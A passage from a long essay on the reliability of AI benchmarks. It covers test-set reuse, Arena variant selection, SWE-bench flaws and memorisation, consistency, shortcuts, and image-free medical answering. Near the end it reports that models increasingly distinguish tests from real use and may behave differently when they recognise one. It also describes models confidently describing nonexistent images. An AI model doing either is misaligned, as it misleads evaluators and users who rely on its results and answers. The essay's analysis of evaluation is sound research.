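| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing which correctly labelled photographs to include therefore changed the level by 14 points, which is about as large as the range of accuracies among the later convolutional networks (the type of model that AlexNet made popular). Because the 83% figure depends so heavily on that choice, it is not a reliable estimate of the share of everyday photographs that a computer can recognise.

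Why would the order survive? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The share of images that the model gets right is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. Take two models with skills 1.5 and 1.2, and set σ to 1. When μ is 0, they score 86% and 80%. When μ rises to 0.6, they score 74% and 66%. Both have dropped a long way, but the better model is still ahead, and by slightly more than before. This happens because a single skill decides the results on both tests. If the new images had called for a different skill, the order could have changed.

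Every model might still have lost the same number of points because of test set reuse, which would also leave their order unchanged. Ruling this out would require two test sets drawn at random from the same pool, with competitors seeing their scores on only one of them.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, had been producing such data for years. It randomly divides each hidden test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that the public leaderboard shows each participant's highest-scoring submission, so luck alone should raise the public scores a little.

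*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The two scores matched closely in 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In the other, the organisers hadn't split the data randomly. In the four competitions with the most submissions, one of which had over 35,000, the gap among the top 10% of submissions was at most about one point. The few large gaps came from the badly split competition and from ones with very little test data, such as 90 or 100 examples.

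So on Kaggle both the level and the order held up. The two studies suggest that test-set reuse did surprisingly little damage, and that ImageNet scores fell because researchers had collected a new set of images. A score is a fair estimate of performance on more examples from the same pool, but it can be a poor one for examples that another team collects in nearly the same way.

This good news has limits. Roelofs and colleagues estimate that a test set needs about 10,000 examples to be reasonably safe from overfitting, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. They also chose not to study changes in rank, because when many teams are nearly tied, small random differences can reorder them without any overfitting. Overfitting does sometimes affect the top places. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle,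 with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Eighth out of nearly 2,000 is still very good, so the team's public rank correctly indicated a strong entry, although not the best one.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Ladder paper and the Kaggle study, bases a broader defence of benchmarks on findings like these. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts most of the critics' points: benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their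 test sets locked away, but they put them on the internet and the field still made progress.

Hardt explains in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies don't. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 largely do well on ImageNet, and those that do well on ImageNet tend to do well elsewhere. To test this further, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could manage. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than accuracy figures, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

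I find the ranking evidence much more convincing than the argument from progress. Faster chips and larger datasets also drove the field forward, and nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet to see how much it contributed. Hardt says that the success of benchmarks is more an observation in hindsight than a scientific lesson. The ranking evidence comes largely from a small group of researchers, four of whom worked on both the ImageNet replication and the Kaggle study. But they released their new test sets, and the Kaggle records are public, so others can check the results.

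The ImageNot result also shows only that a ranking of designs carried over, because the researchers retrained every model. That ranking is what a researcher needs when deciding which design to develop further. A company buying a finished model needs a ranking of finished models, which differ in their training data as well as their design.

Hardt agrees that language models have made rankings less trustworthy, and he gives several reasons. One is that many benchmarks now combine lots of tasks, so adding a weak model can reorder the leaders. Another is that the models no longer share a training set.

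### Unequal preparation

Everyone who competed on ImageNet could train on the same photographs, but companies train language models on different collections of text, and outsiders usually don't know what is in them. One developer may have included thousands of practice questions that resemble a benchmark, perhaps without breaking any rule, which would give its model a larger d in the formula.

Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. His remedy is for evaluators to give each model the same extra training on material for the task before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 66%, but after identical training A scores 72% and B 75%. A was ahead because of its preparation, and B seems to be the better learner.

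The adjusted ranking is the right one for someone who takes the score as a sign of wider ability. But someone who wants to use a model for questions just like those in the test should choose A, because it is currently better at them. The adjustment also requires evaluators to train the models themselves, which outsiders can seldom do with the leading ones.

### Picking the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to chess ratings, turns millions of votes into a score for each model. Visitors keep bringing new requests, so nobody can memorise the answers, which ought to make the ranking harder to corrupt than one from a fixed test.

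Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the Arena, see the scores, and release only the version they liked best. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private tests from academic labs in that period.

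Picking the top score is a problem even if all the variants are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance, but a company could have kept the higher score and withdrawn the other. If 27 identical models each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

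They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both promising in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of this gap may be real, because one version may suit the Arena's voters better. The paper is less clear about how much a company gains by testing more variants. One passage says ten variants add about 100 points in simulation, and another says twenty add about 50.

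The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) shared less than a third. In an experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This is another case of unequal preparation, even though models cannot memorise the answers on the Arena. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

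The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that all providers may test several variants, and that the bias from picking the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after the release. According to The Decoder, the operators also said that the ranking includes only the released model and no results from internal tests. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that an early version of the reply did not address companies using those tests to choose which model to release.

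Both sides have a point, since picking the best variant has two effects. The winner's score includes some good luck, which fresh votes will gradually remove. The winner is also the variant that best suits the Arena's voters, and fresh votes will only confirm that. If those voters have good judgement, the company has found its best model, and the only objection is that its rivals didn't get the same chance. But if they like, for example, confident answers whether or not they are correct, the company has found its most confident model, and more votes will make its place in the ranking look more certain.

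### The software around the model

On coding benchmarks, d can also come from the scaffold. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone could move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. If one company reports 78% with a scaffold it spent months refining, and another reports 74% with a basic one, we can't say which model is better.

The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in the same scaffold for one of their rankings. This makes the comparison fairer, though perhaps not completely fair, because a model may have been trained more with one set of tools than another. But it doesn't measure how well a model performs inside its own company's coding product, which is what a firm planning to use the two together should want to know.

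Smaller details of the set-up matter too. Epoch AI reports on its SWE-bench page that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A score of 80% on 484 tasks could correspond to anything between 77.4% and 80.6% on the full set, depending on how the system would do on the other 16. If one model was tested before the upgrade and another after it, some of the difference between their scores may come from the scaffold.

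### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had several of these faults. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and announced on 23 February 2026 that it would no longer report the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

It picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. (News reports sometimes give this figure without mentioning that it refers to the 138 difficult tasks and not to all 500.)

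In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. According to the bug report, pylint's diagrams should take account of Python's type hints. The human programmer who fixed the problem added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import a function by that name. A system that solves the problem correctly but gives its function a different name will fail.

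In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy task comes from a code change that fixed three problems. The description given to the AI system covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, and OpenAI saw models repeatedly fix that one and then fail the tests. The other 5.1% had various faults.

If these had been the only problems, the ranking might still have been trustworthy. A test that no system can pass lowers every system's score by the same amount, so it adds to b. But some systems were passing tests they shouldn't have been able to pass. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from outside the task, namely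 that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. It gave another model, GPT-5, the details of each task and let it question three models over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions:

- **GPT-5.2**, given a task number and a fragment of the description, produced the exact change that the human programmer had made, including the file and function it belonged in.
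- **Claude Opus 4.5** recalled a four-line change to an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
- **Gemini 3 Flash**, given only a task number, reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, because they had the extra information needed to pass the faulty tests. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and no longer reflected real improvements in programming.

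The evidence that models had memorised some tasks is very strong, but the evidence about how this affected the ranking is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points memorisation added to each model's score. If every model had memorised about the same amount, the order could still be roughly right. OpenAI also has an interest in the results because it competes on this benchmark, although its examples of memorisation include one of its own models.

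The problem seems to have grown since then. If about 82 of the 500 tasks have serious faults, the other 418 have none that the audit looked for. A system that solved only those 418 would score 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, which is 475 tasks if it was tested on the full set, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have become very good at predicting what a project's programmers would have done, or it may have memorized the answers, and the score would be the same either way.

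OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, by AI agents and human engineers, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The agents' review counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*).

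This time, the engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was the opposite, that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A benchmark that rejects some good work and accepts some bad work can still have a believable average, because the two errors partly cancel out. But the errors may lower some systems' scores and raise others'. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warns that flawed questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

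### When nearly everyone passes

Even a flawless benchmark stops being useful for ranking once the leading systems solve almost all of it. For years, researchers tested new machine learning ideas on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers consider it solved. Its test set has 10,000 digits, so the best methods get about 13 wrong. If another method gets 16 wrong, the difference is three digits, and some of those may be so badly written that people would disagree about them.

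Researchers call this saturation. The level remains mostly reliable, since a program that scores 99.87% on MNIST really can read digits of that kind. The ranking becomes less reliable because the leading programs have little room left to differ. The opposite happened on ImageNet, where the level changed but the ranking stayed the same.

A flawed benchmark can saturate well below 100%. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed near 81%, and many of the tasks that AI systems were still failing had tests that rejected correct solutions. Someone looking only at the leaderboard could have concluded instead that the systems were having trouble with the last fifth of ordinary programming work.

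### What each fault does to the level and the order

Whether a ranking survives depends mostly on whether a fault affects all the systems alike.

| Fault | Effect on the level | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a large hidden test set | Small in practice | Small, except among near-ties |
| Harder or easier examples | Can be large | Small if one skill decides both tests |
| Tests that reject correct solutions | Too low | Small if all systems fail them alike |
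| Memorised answers or extra preparation | Too high | Can be large, since exposure differs |
| Picking the best of many variants | Too high | Favours whoever tests the most |
| Different scaffolds | Up or down | Can be large unless all systems share one |
| Saturation | Small | Lost among the leaders |

The size of the lead also matters. If scaffolds can shift a score by 15 points, a four-point gap between systems with different scaffolds is weak evidence for their ranking, but a 30-point gap probably isn't due to the scaffold. Memorisation is harder to allow for, because outsiders rarely know how much of a benchmark each model has seen.

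## What an average score does not show about robustness

Even if a benchmark's tests are fair, no answers have leaked, and every system runs in the same scaffold, its score is an average over many questions. Two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. People who ask whether a system is robust usually want to know about those failures, although they use the word in at least three senses.

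Robustness can mean that a system copes with distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases in the test and the cases it handles later. A program that reads X-rays well at one hospital may do badly at another that uses different machines. Robustness can also mean consistency, or giving the right answer every time someone repeats a question or changes it slightly. A third meaning is resistance to attack, which is a separate problem because an attacker searches for failures. A system can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, the X-ray program might be consistent at the first hospital and still do badly at the second.

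### Two systems that both score 90%

Imagine that System A always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong, while System B has a 90% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Both will score about 90% on a benchmark. But if an evaluator asks every question ten times, A will be right all ten times on 90% of the questions, and B on only about 35%, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

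| Share of questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in ten tries | 90% | almost 100% |
| Right on all ten tries | 90% | 35% |
| Right by majority vote of five tries | 90% | 99% |

Error bars don't reveal the difference, because they would be the same for both systems.

Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. If a system's average score is p, the share of questions it gets right on all of k tries must lie between pᵏ and p. The share is pᵏ if the system is equally likely to get every question right, and p if it gets each question either always right or always wrong. For an average of 90% and ten tries, the range is 35% to 90%.

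B is sometimes the better choice. A programmer who can test each answer would rather have B, because she can keep asking until it gets the answer right. If she can't test the answers, she can still ask B five times and take the most common answer, which won't help with A. But A's failures are predictable, so a company could learn which questions it gets wrong and give those to a person. If a job requires correct answers to ten different questions, both systems will succeed only about 35% of the time.

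Rare failures take many repeats to find. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt that succeeds on the first few tries may still have a real chance of failing. If a model fails 5% of the time on some question, four tries will all succeed about 81% of the time. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes running each prompt in a set of data science prompts about 100 times, which revealed patterns of instability that a single run does not show. A hundred tries would almost certainly expose a 5% failure rate, but a 1% failure rate would go undetected more than a third of the time. At that rate, a company that handles a million requests a day would see about 10,000 failures daily.

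Rewording a question is a slightly harder test than repeating it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines the reliability gap as the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording minus the share it answers correctly in every wording. It treats the first share as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows. On multiple-choice tests, guessing can inflate that share. A model that knows nothing and guesses at random among four options each time will be right on at least one of five wordings 76% of the time.

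### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of consistency together. The Google team started with social media posts in which people showed new AI models making silly mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same sort. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

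The 544 questions are grouped into families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

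Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, and 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. Under the strict rule they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it too could solve nearly every family when given several chances. So the models were mostly able to answer these questions, but didn't do so every time.

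The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 92.4% of families right under the strict rule. If its errors had fallen at random, like System B's, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore have clustered in a few families, as System A's would, although unlike System A it sometimes got those questions right.

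The strict rule also separates the leaders better. The top three scored 97.8%, 97.3% and 96.8% on one try, which is close to saturation, while the strict scores of the top five spread over 12 points. Strict scores are less precise, however, because there are only 136 families. Astra's strict score has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, compared with about 0.6 for its ordinary score.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Faisal reports that models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in another 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Earlier in the year, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had also listed counting objects in an image among the simple tasks that leading systems struggled with.

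These percentages don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so a random sample of easy questions would presumably produce fewer failures. At least three of four human raters solved each original question, but according to Faisal the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models. Nobody seems to have asked the raters the same questions four times, so we can't say whether people are more consistent than the models or just make different mistakes. Google seems unlikely to have designed the exam to favour its own models, since an OpenAI model came first.

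### Equal scores from different models

Repeating the same questions can't show how a system will cope with distribution shift, because two systems with equal scores might differ on new data. Similarly, the pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) both satisfy x + y = 10, so checking only the sum can't distinguish them, but x − y is 0 for the first pair and 8 for the second.

Training in machine learning is often underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this term for a training process that could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models training produces is more or less arbitrary, and may depend on the random seed, the number that sets the model's random starting values. A larger test set from the same source wouldn't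 distinguish the models, because they are equally good on that source.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the problem by training models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the seed, and then giving them stress tests. They describe three kinds:

- A **stratified** test splits the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the results.
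- A **shifted** test uses new data that differ in a chosen way, such as photographs with added noise or from another camera.
- A **contrastive** test changes one thing in a single example and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should.

In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with nearly the same ordinary scores performed differently on these tests. Since some did much worse than others, the training data must have left open which solution to learn. If every model had lost ten points, the likely explanation would have been that the new data were harder, or that the training data had misled all the models in the same way.

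The models studied in 2020 were much smaller than today's, but the argument doesn't depend on their size. It requires only that several solutions fit the training data equally well, and a larger model can usually represent more solutions. The researchers were fairly hopeful about remedies, since their results suggested that developers could push a model towards the solution they want without lowering its ordinary score. Developers would have to specify that solution and test for it.

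### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One unwanted solution is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the spots they suspected. The ink is useful evidence on test images from the same clinics, so a program would have to use it to get the best score. That evidence would be missing if a clinic used the program before a doctor had marked the skin.

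Models also use shortcuts on text tasks. In one standard task, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model scored 89.4% on this task. The same type of model scored 61.6% when the researchers trained it on the second sentence alone, with nothing to compare it to. Guessing would score about 33%. The researchers therefore argue that 61.6% is the right baseline for judging whether a model compares the sentences.

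Developers of language models can accidentally create shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of training data in which 90% of the correct answers happen to include an irrelevant date. The model may learn that dates make answers correct and start adding dates where they don't belong.

Average scores hide shortcuts that work most of the time. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. A model that looks mainly at the background will do well on average but badly on a picture of a duck in a forest. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) starts from a model that gets only 57.3% right in the group of pictures it does worst on. Kumar slightly disturbs the training pictures and looks for those where the trained model's answer changes. These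 tend to be pictures that the shortcut doesn't fit. Giving them more weight in training raised the worst group's accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for a method that is given each picture's group.

### X-ray questions without the X-ray

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 training questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest public set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, some of which nobody could tell apart from genuine ones.

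The model must have been using clues in the questions. Some wrong options are easy to rule out, some conditions are much more common than others, and programs that write questions leave patterns in them. The model dates from about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data probably didn't include the test questions. But it was then trained on 100,000 similar ones, a preparation that the other models and the radiologists didn't have. The result shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without using the X-rays, but not that the other models ignored them.

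Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average and seldom said that anything was missing. In a separate test with 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, the models confidently described the pictures more than 60% of the time on average. For example, one read out a Texas licence plate. If a patient's scan fails to upload, a model that behaves like this may give a diagnosis anyway, and a benchmark that always supplies the picture won't reveal the problem.

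The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two. I would put less weight on these figures than on the others. With five options per question, random guessing by three models would remove about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The researchers removed 74% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, so some questions do contain clues, but the share is less than 74%. The changes in rank were also slight. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after the cleaning. The other two models swapped places on two benchmarks, but their final gaps were one and two points on about 400 to 500 questions, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on one general benchmark disappeared,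 which is a larger change.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it uses the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the picture, and treats the result only as an indirect sign. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a more direct, contrastive test, keeping the question the same but replacing the X-ray with another patient's. If the question is whether the lung has collapsed, and only the first patient's has, the answer should change. As a control, they swapped in X-rays from patients with the same condition, where the answer should stay the same.

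They tested eight systems that anyone can download, with these results:

- **LLaVA-Med-7B**, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed.
- **Mistral-Small-4** changed about 15% of its correct answers when the condition changed, and about 14% when it didn't, so it was reacting to the new picture but not to the illness.
- **Gemma-4-26B** changed 54% when the condition changed and 22% when it didn't. It was clearly using the X-ray, but it still kept almost half of its answers when they had become wrong. Three other systems behaved similarly.
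- **Two text-only models**, which the researchers included for comparison, never saw an X-ray, so swapping it made no difference.

Across all 2,548 questions, one of the text-only models scored 55.3%, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4. It usually answered "yes", a shortcut that became much less accurate under a distribution shift in which only the mix of patients changed. The model scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the patient always had the condition, but 46.4% on another group where slightly more than half the patients didn't have it.

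The best image-reading system did beat that text-only model by about ten points on questions that required the picture, when the researchers gave equal weight to patients with and without each condition. But on a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored 50% to 73%, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%. These were fairly small models, so the results may not apply to the leading ones.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts the rest

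A defender of benchmarks could reply that these are special cases, and that a system that does better on the ordinary test will usually do better on shifted data too. There is good evidence for this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models and tested each on held-out data from its own source and on data from elsewhere. They plotted one accuracy against the other, after stretching the scale so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. (The first-named Miller isn't the one who wrote about error bars.) In most cases the models fell close to a straight line:

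| Training data | Shifted test | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new set of similar pictures | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs up to 2013 | Photographs from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

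The ImageNet replication, which found that rankings held on new photographs, is another example of this pattern. Surprisingly, older methods and neural networks often fell on the same line relating ordinary scores to scores on shifted data. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the line, but not above it. In these cases, developers who worked only on the ordinary score also improved performance on the shifted data.

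Theory alone wouldn't have predicted this. The classical result says that a model's accuracy on two sources can differ by at most some distance between the sources:

|accuracy on old data − accuracy on new data| ≤ distance

If the distance between the old and new data is 0.3 and a model scores 90% on the old data, it could score anything from 60% to 100% on the new data. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely on this kind of gap when they argue that excellent test results guarantee nothing once the data change. They are right that there is no guarantee, but a buyer choosing between two models doesn't need one if the model that does better on the old data nearly always does better on the new data too.

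The straight lines also limit how much underspecification can matter. If models with the same ordinary accuracy have nearly the same accuracy on satellite photographs from later years, accuracy on those photographs depends little on which of the models training happened to produce.

### Where the line breaks

The line doesn't hold for every shift. One exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that models classify by whether they contain a tumour. Miller and colleagues trained models on images from some of the hospitals and tested them on images from another, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Training on artificially altered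 images reduced it, but a lot remained.

A hospital that chose among these models by their ordinary scores would be choosing almost at random. It could find out which one works best for it by testing them on just a few hundred of its own labelled images.

The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data also fails for some artificial changes, such as random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, although it holds for fog. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can even be negative, with more accurate models doing worse on shifted data, when the data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. The skin cancer program suggests how this could happen. As it gets better at using the ink, it does better in the clinics that supplied the training images but may learn less about the skin.

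Even where the line holds, it may not help much in choosing among the top models. The models in the 2021 study ranged from very simple methods to the best networks of the time, and the correlation, like completeness, would probably be lower among the top few. The study also covered models trained on one known collection of pictures. For a chatbot trained on much of the internet, it isn't obvious which questions count as familiar and which as shifted, so it is hard even to plot the line.

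### Changes that nobody put in the test

The other part of the defence is that benchmarks can also measure robustness. Humanity's First Exam tests consistency. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests robustness to one kind of shift in sound recognition. It changes which background noises go with which sounds, so that a program that has learned to recognise traffic instead of the car horn will make mistakes. Accuracy falls further as the backgrounds become more misleading. A leaderboard that included such tests would be more complete than one with only an average score.

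A robustness test covers only the changes its designers chose to include. SpurAudio varies the background, so a system could pass it and still fail on recordings from a cheap microphone. Humanity's First Exam varies the wording, objects and layout of its questions, but it doesn't cover users who mix two languages.

The X-ray researchers found an example of this in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark made by revising an older test and removing questions that text-only models could solve. The leading models still answered 45% to 50% of it correctly without the pictures. This may be partly because the usual way to find such questions is to tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when they left the picture out without saying so. The usual method will therefore miss some of the questions it is meant to find.

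Training against known shortcuts may offer some protection against unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes training two image-reading models on many kinds of misleading cue and testing them on kinds left out of the training. Their accuracy on the new kinds rose as the training included more kinds, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, perhaps because the models had relied on shortcuts to get some of those right. A buyer who looked only at the score on ordinary pictures would therefore have preferred the less robust version.

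Test makers can also ask other people for ideas. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This should widen the range of failures the exam covers. The exam needs new questions anyway, since Google says leading models have improved significantly on it over the past six months.

Adding more questions to a benchmark won't show whether a model behaves differently in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between a test and real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may be consistent across every repeat and rewording and still be a poor guide to what it does for a customer.

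## Explanatory depth and the difference between predicting and explaining

People who understand why a system works can sometimes predict how it would behave under changes that no robustness test includes. But a system can reach the top of a leaderboard without anyone understanding why it works.

Tides are an old example of the difference. A harbour master can make a good tide table by recording high water for years and extending the pattern, without knowing what causes it. Someone who combines the theory of gravity with measurements of the harbour can predict the tides about as well. As long as the moon stays in its orbit, a benchmark of tide predictions couldn't distinguish the two methods. But we can't use the table to work out what the tides would be if the moon were 10% further away. According to the theory, the moon's effect on the tides falls with the cube of its distance, so its contribution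 would shrink to 1/1.1³, or about 75%, of what it is now.

### What makes one explanation deeper than another

The philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, call this quality explanatory depth. On their account, an explanation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes, so that people can use it to answer more questions of the form "what if things had been different?" A shallow example is an equation for the height of a plant:

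height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

If the equation correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with a little more water, it does explain the height. But the equation would fail if the gardener poured a whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants grow should still work in that case, so it would be a deeper explanation.

The questions have to be about interventions, in which someone changes one thing and leaves alone everything that isn't affected by the change. A falling barometer reading predicts rain, but forcing the needle back up won't prevent the rain, so the reading doesn't explain it.

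Hitchcock and Woodward also compare two laws of falling objects. Galileo's law gives the distance in metres that an object falls in t seconds:

h = 4.9t²

Newton's laws lead to

h = ½ × (GM/R²) × t²

where G is a constant, M is the mass of the planet and R is its radius. On Earth, GM/R² is about 9.8, so both formulas give the same answer for a stone dropped from a tower. Only the second also covers a stone dropped on Mars, or on an Earth with twice the mass, where it would fall twice as far in the same time. Galileo's law treats the planet as a fixed background, while Newton's turns it into something we can vary. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

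Covering more subjects doesn't make an explanation deeper. If we join Galileo's law of falling bodies to a law about gases, the combination makes predictions about both subjects, but it explains falling stones no better than Galileo's law alone. Depth can also conflict with accuracy. Older institutional economics often described particular markets accurately but explained little about them. The modern theory of industrial organisation explains more, but it describes individual firms less accurately because it leaves out details about them.

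### How a wrong model can predict better

Statisticians have their own version of this distinction. For Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explanatory modelling means testing ideas about causes, and predictive modelling means forecasting new cases. The average squared error of a forecast has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

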